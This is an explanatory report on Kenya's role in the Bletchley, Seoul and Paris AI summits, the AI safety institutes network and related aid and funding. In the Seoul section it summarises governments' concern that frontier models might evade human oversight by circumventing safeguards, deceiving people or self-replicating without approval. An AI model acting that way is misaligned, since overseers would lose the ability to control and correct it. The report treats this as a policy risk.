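# Kenya at the international AI summits: Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

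## The summit series and Kenya's part at Bletchley Park

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom held the first one, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026 and invited more than 100 countries, according to IDRC, the Canadian state agency that funds research in developing countries. Kenya took part in the first three and each time endorsed the main text open to it.

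The summits' declarations and statements are not legally binding. A treaty creates duties under international law, and states usually sign and ratify it through a formal procedure. At the summits, delegations agree on a text, and the host publishes it with a list of the countries that support it. No court can enforce these texts, and no inspector checks compliance. They can still matter because officials can cite them later when asking for money or a seat at a meeting.

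### Who speaks for Kenya

Two offices handle Kenya's AI diplomacy. One is the ministry for information, communications and the digital economy (the ICT ministry), led by a Cabinet Secretary, the Kenyan title for a minister. Eliud Owalo held the post at the time of Bletchley and had courted investors for the digital economy earlier that year (Abuya, 2023, *Owalo Calls for Investors to Support Digital Economy Agenda*). He had left the post by the end of July 2024. Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u succeeded him, and President William Ruto gave the ministry to William Kabogo in December 2024.

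Philip Thigo is the Special Envoy on Technology in the president's office. *Ambassador Philip Thigo*, a profile from the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum, describes his post as the first of its kind in Africa. His background is in civic technology. *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo*, a biography from the UN's ECOSOC, credits him with co-creating Uchaguzi, a platform for monitoring elections. According to CIO Africa's *Amb Philip Thigo Named in Apolitical's 2025 Global AI Governance Leaders*, in October 2023 he also joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose members serve in a personal capacity.

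Philip Thigo may not have been envoy yet when the Bletchley summit met. The programme entry in World Governments Summit's *Philip Thigo* (2024), for a panel that February, still lists him as an adviser to the Kenyan government. He has outlasted the ministers, though. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that he spoke on AI safety as Special Envoy in September 2026.

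### Why the invitation mattered

Before Bletchley, most intergovernmental work on AI took place in groups that Kenya did not belong to. The G7 had its Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, had its AI principles, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brought together governments interested in responsible AI. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank counted nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the three: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. British officials wanted countries from every region and income group at the summit.

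Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states at Bletchley Park, out of more than fifty on the continent. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights but not the African Union.

Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023, while Kenya had neither an AI strategy nor an AI law, as Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* pointed out. Kenya relied instead on its Data Protection Act of 2019. It did have recent experience with a technology dispute. A couple of months before the summit, the government had stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, from signing up more Kenyans while it looked into privacy and security.

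### What Kenya agreed to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is just over a thousand words long, and five of its passages are relevant to Kenya.

The best-known passage of the Bletchley Declaration concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, together with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The governments warn that people may misuse these systems on purpose, and that developers may lose control of systems whose behaviour does not match human intentions. They are most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Kenya endorsed this judgement about systems that other countries build, and none of the companies on the summit's guest list was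 Kenyan.

The Declaration says that developers of such systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluation. This is arguably the most useful passage for a country that gets its AI from abroad, since it assigns testing to those who build the models. The follow-up is weak, because governments only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and no company has to report anything to the Kenyan government.

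The governments also plan risk-based policies at home, but a proviso that appears twice allows approaches to differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. Kenya could therefore endorse the text without changing any laws. The proviso also let both China and the United States endorse it, and it leaves little against which to measure a country's compliance.

The governments "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and close the development gap. The passage includes no amount, deadline or donor, so any money for Kenya had to come from elsewhere.

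The last promise is to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". This later had consequences for Kenya, which in November 2024 became the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that at Bletchley itself every country present welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisory panel would include representatives of the participating countries, which gave Kenya a claim to a seat.

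### What "signing" amounts to

News reports said Kenya had signed the Declaration. Quenum (2023), in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*, called it a global convention, which would make it a treaty. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), lists Kenya among the countries "endorsing" the text, but also quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, describing an agreement "signed by attendees".

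"Endorsed" is the accurate word for what Kenya did, because the Declaration's official page carries no signatures. The text ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union under the heading "The countries represented were". Despite that heading, two differences from the guest list show that the list tracks agreement rather than attendance. New Zealand was a confirmed guest but is missing from the original list, and according to a note it joined the commitment on 23 October 2024. Chile is on the Declaration's list but was not among the confirmed guests.

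### The session without Kenya

No published record found so far names Kenya's representative at Bletchley Park. The guest list gives only governments, and Condia's report names the Nigerian and Rwandan ministers but no Kenyan. Owalo is the obvious candidate because the British government published a statement from him on the opening day, but he could have supplied it without attending.

Kenya did not take part in a smaller meeting on 2 November about how governments and companies would test the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No African or Latin American government took part, nor did China or India.

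The group planned for governments to ensure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society. Governments would work on shared testing methods. As its contribution, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests models and studies their risks.

Two commitments in the statement concern countries in Kenya's position. Governments would share test results, where safe and appropriate, with other countries in which a model "will be deployed", and they would "as appropriate, look to support" testing capabilities with partners in developing countries. Kenya had endorsed the general principle of safety testing on Wednesday, and on Thursday eleven other participants worked out who would do the testing. The small format is defensible, since a government without testers or a frontier company has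 little to contribute to a testing plan. But that makes the promise to build up testers in developing countries the part that matters to Kenya, and it is the vaguest line in the document.

### Owalo's statement and the AI for Development programme

The only words from a Kenyan minister in the British summit papers are about aid. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), a press release of 1 November, quotes him and spells his name "Owallo". He welcomed a coalition that would open up opportunities and broaden preparedness for risks, and said it would "ensure that developing countries are not left behind in the AI revolution". The reference to preparedness is the closest he came to the subject of the summit, and he did not mention frontier AI.

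He was speaking about AI for Development, an £80 million collaboration between Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, with £38 million of it from Britain. The aims were specific:

- bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages
- create or enlarge at least eight responsible-AI research labs at African universities
- help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI
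- make five or more African countries influential in the global debate on AI
- lower the barriers for African innovators, working with the private sector.

Nigeria was to get postgraduate training and local datasets. Kenya, according to the release, was to get support for "innovation and scaling", which means taking tools that work in a pilot and spreading them widely.

AI4D's own history, *About*, traces the programme to a scheme that Canada and Sweden began in Africa in 2020, which the British money consolidated and expanded. In 2024 Britain and Canada added £20 million to extend the work to Asia and the Pacific, so the programme's growth since Bletchley does not mean more money for Kenya. The extension also makes later totals hard to compare. In February 2026 DIGIT put the programme at £58 million, which equals the original British share plus the extension, while ThePrint put it at more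 than £100 million.

The fullest account of results is *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). By April 2025 the FCDO had paid out about £6.5 million of a £53 million budget that runs to March 2029. The officials who run the programme scored it A+. Eight of the British-backed university labs were in place, which met the target of at least eight, and two more were to follow.

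On paper, Kenya benefited from the first year. It had one of the labs, the policy hub for East Africa and a network on AI and food security. The African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi was mentoring 13 innovators from across the continent, and grantees helped draft Kenya's national AI strategy. The review also describes a tool that turns spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language and a chatbot called BESHTE, from the University of Embu. The chatbot talks to young people about HIV in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang, and about 500 young people had used it.

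Both tools, however, began in the phase before the British money arrived, and the "scaling" promised to Kenya had barely started. The ministry set no target for scaling in the first year, and the only scaled-up product it counted, a maternal-health messaging service from Jacaranda Health, also came from the earlier phase. This is not a serious failing in the first year of a five-year programme, but it is weak evidence that Britain had kept its promise on scaling in Kenya.

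The programme was still running in 2026, but its newest projects were outside Kenya. In late 2025 it set up an African hub on AI safety, peace and security at the University of Cape Town, according to IDRC, which manages the programme with the British ministry. In February 2026 Britain also announced a computing centre in Cape Town and money for an African languages hub run by the research community Masakhane, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026). Kenya benefits indirectly from the languages hub, which helped choose the winners of a grant competition listed by Microsoft. One winner is a World Health Organization project in Kenya that will build health tools in Kiswahili and nine other languages.

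By February 2026 the coalition that Owalo praised had lost the United States, a founding partner. In New Delhi that month, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, described the programme as a partnership with Canada, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the Gates Foundation, but did not include the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026). British funding looks secure for now but not abundant. ICTworks, a specialist blog, found that the ministry's entire technology directorate has £70 million over three years.

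### The dispute over the agenda

Critics complained at the time that the summit focused on hypothetical catastrophes while AI was already hurting people. CSIS called this the greatest point of contention during and after the meeting. The most quoted version of the criticism came from the US vice president, Kamala Harris, in a speech at the American embassy on the first day. She asked whether, when a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, "is that not existential for him?" Others objected to who was invited. Many civil society groups met separately at the British Library because they were not invited, and half of the 40 industry organisations on the list were based in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

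The complaint is stronger from Kenya's point of view, because rich countries that focus on what future models might do may neglect the gap between countries that make AI and countries that only receive it.

Records of the first day show that the summit discussed these things, contrary to the claim that it ignored them. Eight roundtables met on 1 November, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each. Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth's brief included global inequality, and its participants called the social risks of existing frontier AI an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The sixth, on national policy, concluded that governments must address the digital divide through education and skills. In the seventh, on international cooperation, one of three priorities for the coming year was to share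 the benefits of AI in ways that narrow global inequalities. The scientists in the eighth wanted "geographical and linguistic inclusion" and warned about concentrated power. According to the UK government's summary as chair, participants also discussed how developing countries may lack the technology to build AI yet still be strongly affected by it.

Inequality was on the agenda, but the critics have a better case when it comes to outcomes. For frontier risk, the outcomes were a testing plan, a scientific report and a new British institute. Equity was the last of eight topics the chair listed for future sessions, and the money for Africa came through an aid programme alongside the summit. None of the eight roundtables had a chair from an African government or institution. The summaries do not attribute remarks to countries, so they do not show whether Kenya's delegate raised any of these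 issues.

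## Seoul, May 2024, and Kenya's entry into the network of AI safety institutes

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They partly addressed the complaint about Bletchley by adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* found some merit in the opposite criticism, that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit unusual. The wider agenda suited countries like Kenya, but the format suited them less because the hosts kept Bletchley's division between a small group of governments and a large one.

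### Leaders online, ministers in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online session for leaders on the evening of 21 May. It lasted less than two hours. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists nine countries and the EU as participants, none of them African, and says Australia joined the resulting texts but not the session. CSIS wrote that the session brought together the same governments as Bletchley, which would include Kenya, but the Japanese list contradicts this.

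The leaders agreed on two texts. In the Seoul Declaration, they backed AI safety institutes, called for bridging digital divides "between and within countries" and promised to include a wide range of others in talks on governing AI, since it will affect every state. In its more practical annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they said they might share information about models, monitor harms and incidents, build tests and datasets together and pool technical resources. They also stated an ambition to develop "an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. Both texts appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries and the EU that agreed to them are the same participants that had discussed safety testing at Bletchley without Kenya.

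Lee Jong Ho, South Korea's science minister, and Michelle Donelan chaired an in-person meeting of ministers on 22 May. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists one session on AI safety and another on wider problems such as energy use, effects on jobs, disinformation and bias. Twenty-seven countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which, like the Bletchley Declaration, is not binding. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African states from Bletchley, endorsed it. China took part in the meeting but did not endorse the Statement.

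### What Kenya accepted

At Bletchley, governments had named fields that worried them, such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further and described what a dangerous model might be able to do. Such a model could meaningfully help non-state groups develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Or it could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. For evasion, the statement covers a model's "propensity", meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capability.

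The ministers also agreed to work on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took precautions. Assessors would measure what a model can do without those precautions. They might then consider how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people could foreseeably misuse it, where it will operate and how many people it will reach. The Statement sets no thresholds. Governments planned to identify them with companies, researchers and civil society, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

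Clause 1.2 of the Statement gives one of its more demanding tasks to countries where companies build frontier AI. Their governments have an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", meaning tests by people outside the company, but only for models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. This applies mainly to the United States. Kenya has no such models to test, and the clause does not oblige anyone to test a model on behalf of the countries that import it. The small group at Bletchley had spoken of sharing results with countries where a model would be deployed, but the Seoul ministers, who planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", did not mention results.

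Kenya took on some work itself in Seoul. The ministers recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI in their countries, covering "deployment and use" as well as development. Kenya has no frontier developer, but the clause still applies because Kenyans use frontier models. All the endorsing governments also share the work on thresholds. The preamble softens these responsibilities with a reference to "different domestic capacities", and the frameworks have no deadline. According to EY (2026), Kenya has since drafted an AI Bill that would sort AI systems by the risks they pose to health, safety, rights, the environment and society. The bill is consistent with what Kenya accepted in Seoul, although the summit may not have influenced it.

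Two clauses address countries in Kenya's position more directly. In clause 1.6, on cooperation between AI safety institutes, ministers recognised "the need for testing methodologies considering cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". Such testing is useful to Kenya because a model that behaves safely in English may not do so in Swahili. In clause 3.2, ministers committed to promoting AI education and capacity building, and recognised a need for more joint research and training with developing countries.

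Clause 3.2 goes slightly further than Bletchley because the help it describes should improve developing countries' abilities in AI "design, development and utilization", which covers making AI as well as using it. The ministers are "committed" to education and digital literacy, but they only "recognize the need" for joint research and training and "seek to ensure" linguistic diversity. As at Bletchley, they named no donor, sum or date.

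### Kenya's unknown delegate

No Kenyan delegate or remarks have turned up in the public records of the summit, and it is uncertain whether Kenya attended. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments as participants, including Rwanda but neither Kenya nor Nigeria. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also omits Kenya from the "main participants" in the ministers' sessions, but includes it among the countries that adopted the Statement.

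Neither list is conclusive. The programme referred to 30 countries, so the British list may be incomplete. Eight of the 27 endorsing countries are missing from it, including Israel, Mexico and the Netherlands. Some may have sent someone the organisers did not list, and others may have agreed to the text without attending. Kenya is recorded as endorsing the Statement but not as being present, so "taking part" in Seoul may mean only that it agreed to the text.

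### Other meetings in Seoul that year

Kenyan officials did speak at other meetings in Seoul in 2024, and it is easy to mistake their remarks for contributions to the summit.

In March, John Tanui, the Principal Secretary (the most senior civil servant) in the ICT ministry, stood in for Owalo at a ministerial conference on AI, digital technologies and democracy. *Kenya Champions Ethical AI Use at International Conference in Seoul* (Ranjan, 2024) reports his speech, and the Kenya News Agency's *Kenya to Collaborate with Global Partners in Ensuring Ethical Use of AI* reports it more fully. Tanui warned that AI could concentrate power, erode privacy, worsen inequality and spread disinformation, and he called for "robust regulations" and effective oversight. He also said automation and AI tools had widened access to credit through the Hustler Fund, a state loan scheme. This is the fullest Kenyan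 statement on AI from Seoul that spring, but Tanui made it two months before the summit, and in the agency's account he did not discuss frontier AI.

South Korea's foreign ministry held an AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' sessions on 22 May, with mostly the same participants. President Ruto came to Seoul for the Korea–Africa Summit and spoke there on 4 June (Ruto, 2024, *Statement by His Excellency William Ruto*).

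The September meeting, on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), belongs to a separate series. Kenya was a co-host, and its defence minister, Soipan Tuya, spoke for the country. According to Nkapapa's *REAIM Summit 2024 Calls for Global Cooperation on Responsible AI Governance*, Tuya committed Kenya to carrying out the summit's Blueprint for Action and to continuing work on a UN resolution about military AI. Kenya therefore had a larger and better documented role in the military meeting than in the AI Seoul Summit.

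### How Kenya joined the Network

The Network grew out of the Statement of Intent. Gina Raimondo, then the US secretary of commerce, announced the Network at the Seoul summit, and the ten countries and the EU behind the Statement were its likely members. In September 2024, however, she and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced a different group. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Statement but were not included. Kenya is the only initial member that had not agreed to the Statement.

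The announcement gives no reason for Kenya's inclusion. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that Kenya had joined instead of Germany and Italy, which had been possible members, but did not explain why. The EU's separate seat is not enough to explain their absence, since France is also in the EU and became a member. Their absence also would not explain why Kenya was chosen.

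American diplomacy with Kenya is the most plausible explanation for Kenya's entry, though no official source found so far confirms it. In April 2024 Raimondo and Owalo announced a partnership on AI, data flows and digital skills. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Facilitating Data Flows* commits both sides to explore possible cooperation on AI, "including potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute", but creates no legal obligations. The Star's *Kenya, US announce joint digital partnership* (2024) wrongly reported that the agreement would bring about "the establishment of the AI Safety Institute". The joint statement referred to the American institute, which already existed.

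On 23 May, the day after the ministers met in Seoul, Ruto was in the United States on a state visit. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President William Ruto of Kenya* (2024), the two presidents said their governments intended to set up a Strategic Dialogue on AI. Biden also announced his intention to make Kenya a Major Non-NATO Ally, the first in sub-Saharan Africa. Four months later, Kenya was on the American list of members of the network of AI safety institutes. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the United States included Kenya as part of a wider effort to build closer ties.

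CSIS gave arguments for and against admitting countries like Kenya. Developing countries might notice risks that the existing members and their companies had missed, and a wider membership would make it easier to build international agreement. But governments without technical staff make cooperation harder and may add little. CSIS suggested that future applicants might have to show a minimum of expertise, and that influence should depend on what each member contributes. The arguments for wider membership favour Kenya, but a strict expertise requirement could put it at a disadvantage.

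### The launch in San Francisco

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States in the chair. According to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce, the members agreed to work together in four areas:

- research on AI safety
- good practice in testing models
- common approaches, for example to interpreting test results
- global inclusion and the sharing of information.

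The meeting covered AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models and risk assessment. Members agreed that risk assessments should, among other things, be transparent, reproducible and open to many kinds of participants. In the mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also affirmed the Seoul Statement of Intent. Kenya therefore accepted the text in November, after others had agreed to it without Kenya in May.

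Philip Thigo led the Kenyan delegation. KBC reported that he called Kenya a "founding member" and said the Network would help to "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". The American fact sheet expresses almost the same hope, to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". In a plenary session, Thigo said the Network should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. That is close to the mission statement, in which members hoped to share benefits among countries "at all stages of development". Diplomats often repeat agreed language at a launch, but the published remarks contain no request or proposal specific to Kenya.

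Australia, South Korea and the United States contributed public funds for research related to AI-generated content, and with private donations the total exceeded $11 million. Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the Network's first joint test, on a model from Meta. The fact sheet records no Kenyan funding or role in leading the test.

### The Network's new name and later work

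In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members, including Kenya. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

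The Network's publications suggest that it has become more technical. In July 2026 it met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference and completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, get a model to show its full capabilities, and keep records. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British institute, AISI, still includes Kenya among the ten members.

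Members published three accompanying articles, and two deal with problems that matter to Kenya. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system in realistic conditions rather than only the model inside it. Such tests could help a country that imports models and builds services on them. France's institute advised evaluators with limited time, computing power and staff to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to begin with lightweight tests. The third article, by Canada's institute, covered what evaluators should disclose. AISI credits none of the three to a Kenyan body.

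### Whether Kenya has an AI safety institute

Kenya had no known AI safety institute when it joined the Network, and no record found up to late 2026 shows that it has created one. In autumn 2024 CSIS wrote that Kenya and Australia had yet to say clearly whether they would set one up. The American invitation allowed for members without an institute by letting them send experts from an "equivalent government-backed scientific office". The mission statement also covers "government mandated offices", but does not name the Kenyan office.

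Later descriptions of the Network do not settle the matter. AISI wrote in 2026 that the Network brings together "Institutes" in ten places, including Kenya. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US centre, used the looser term "government bodies" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. NIST's term is safer because it fits a ministry or an envoy's office as well as a laboratory.

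Kenya's AI Bill would not fill the gap by itself. It would set up an Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from government, scientific bodies, business and civil society, to advise on emerging risks, ethics and changes in work. EY's account of the committee's mandate does not include testing models.

In September 2026, Capital FM reported, Thigo announced a different initiative, a declaration on cooperation in AI safety that Kenya was working on with other countries, including Australia and Britain. Kenya wanted to pay particular attention to protecting children. Capital FM's report does not mention a Kenyan institute. Kenya has the diplomats to work on a declaration, but to take a full part in the Network's testing it would need engineers and evaluators with a budget and access to models.

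## Paris, February 2025: public interest AI and the agreements Kenya endorsed

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a May memo from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, says French officials wanted to take the discussion beyond risks. The summit had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and international governance. Public interest AI means data, tools and models that funders pay for and share for public benefit. Kenya endorsed two texts in Paris and became a partner in a new fund for public interest AI.

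### The delegation and the preparatory talks

Paris is the only one of the three summits for which Kenya's delegates are on record by name. William Kabogo, whom President Ruto had nominated to run the ICT ministry only in December, led the delegation with Philip Thigo, according to TechTrendsKE's *CS Kabogo, Amb. Thigo Lead Kenyan Delegation as France AI Summit Begins*. Kenya, along with Mauritania, Senegal, South Africa and Togo, had also helped prepare the summit through working groups and steering committees.

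This is a larger role than any on record for Kenya before Bletchley or Seoul, though Kenya shared it with many others. The organisers involved more than 700 stakeholders in five working groups, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. No published record found so far shows which groups Kenya joined or what it proposed.

Any influence Kenya had on the main text probably came during this preparatory work. On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, EU officials sent member states a version "to be adopted" in Paris (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). Its first line still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries.

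At a press conference, staff of the Élysée, the French president's office, said they had spent a year talking with African countries about what AI meant for them and what they needed. They said these conversations had inspired the summit's main financial initiative, a fund for "general interest AI" that would raise public and private money and open up access to AI in Africa and elsewhere. The fund had no formal name yet, and the organisers later launched it as Current AI. The officials' account is plausible, but France had an interest in presenting a French-led fund as an answer to African requests. As TechTrendsKE reports it, the officials did not trace any idea to Kenya in particular.

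No remarks by Kabogo or Thigo at the summit itself have turned up. The consultancy Dalberg (2025) lists Kenya among the African countries whose leaders attended. It describes talks on data centres, skills and funding between ministers from Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo, but mentions no Kenyan minister taking part. Seven countries, including Morocco and Rwanda but not Kenya, announced an interest in joining the Global Partnership on AI, whose 44 members met informally during the summit, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs.

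The African Union's view is better documented. Amani Abou-Zeid, its outgoing commissioner for infrastructure and energy, called for investment in high-performance computing and skilled people, and for data to flow freely with privacy protected. The African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025) also quotes her warning that badly designed systems "can perpetuate existing inequalities". She described preserving African languages and cultures as an ethical issue.

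### What the Paris Statement covers

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The English version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) sets six priorities:

- make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- help innovation to thrive and avoid market concentration
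- encourage uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- make AI sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforce international cooperation on governance.

Alongside the priorities, some of the governments launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

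Several passages suit Kenya. The signatories stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries to build AI capacity. They also acknowledge the African Union's continental AI strategy and list linguistic diversity among the questions that need global reflection. As at Bletchley and Seoul, they set no sum or deadline for helping countries build capacity.

The Statement covers safety in much less detail than the two earlier texts. In its one short paragraph on the subject, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They do not mention frontier AI, biological or chemical weapons, or models that escape human control. The Statement does not mention risk thresholds either, although ministers in Seoul had hoped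 to have proposals for them before Paris.

When Kenya attended the Network's first meeting in November 2024, the Kenya News Agency reported that the outcomes would inform the Paris summit. The Statement does not mention the Network or AI safety institutes.

The signatories singled out one risk, the threat to information integrity, but even that got little attention. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the mention of information integrity but objected that governments had committed to no concrete measures.

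### Who endorsed it

The first list of supporters, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Seven of the countries are African: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. A later list has 61 countries, eight of them African, and the same two organisations. Only three African states had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. China, which had declined to endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement, endorsed the Paris Statement. Both lists appear under the heading "Signatory countries", but the Paris Statement is no more binding than its predecessors.

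The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the summit statement. The American government gave no immediate reason, according to Reuters. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would only join initiatives in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text offered too little of practical use on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

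On the day, the Élysée said that more countries might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Some did, but no record of a later American or British signature has been found. By May 2025 the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs counted 64 countries and organisations, one more than the later list contains.

Kenya therefore endorsed a text that two of its closest partners in AI diplomacy had turned down. Britain was paying for much of AI for Development, and the United States had announced Kenya as a member of the Network. Nothing found so far suggests that Kenya suffered any consequences for endorsing it, and all three countries were still members of the Network in July 2026.

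### Current AI and Kenya's support for it

Current AI started with $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. It planned to widen access to datasets in fields such as health and education, pay for open-source tools, and develop ways to audit AI systems and measure their effects on society and the environment.

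Kenya's support seems to have been political rather than financial. Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists "core partners" and "country partners" separately. The core partners are the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic organisations. The nine country partners are Kenya, Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. France appears on both lists, which suggests that a country could become a partner without giving money.

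An AFP report in Gulf News, *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*, also does not name Kenya among the governments that would provide funding. It lists France, Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria. The list was not meant to be complete, so it does not rule out a Kenyan contribution, but no published figure for one has turned up. France alone put in €100 million.

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. It gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, less than one percent of the commitments announced in Paris. Asked whether such small grants could make a difference, chief executive Ayah Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure". Total commitments were still only a little above $400 million.

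One of the projects is to build datasets for more than 50 African languages. The Next Web does not name the grant recipients, but the Masakhane Research Foundation is a likely candidate because it works on African languages and is based in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast. It already had a larger backer in the Gates Foundation, whose *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists a commitment of almost $5 million in September 2025 for language models and tools to serve a billion speakers of African languages. If Masakhane is the Kenyan recipient, the work is based in Kenya but also benefits the rest of the continent.

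The public interest AI platform in the Paris Statement is closely related to Current AI, and the documents do not clearly distinguish the two. The governments behind the platform promised to support technical assistance, training, and shared data, models and computing. The Élysée first named nine founding members, including Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, and Switzerland became the tenth. All of them except India were also country partners of Current AI. The Statement does not name Current AI or specify how much each founding member would contribute.

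### The Paris Charter

The same ten governments (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland) endorsed a separate text, *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025). Rwanda, which like Kenya had endorsed the main texts at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, was not among them.

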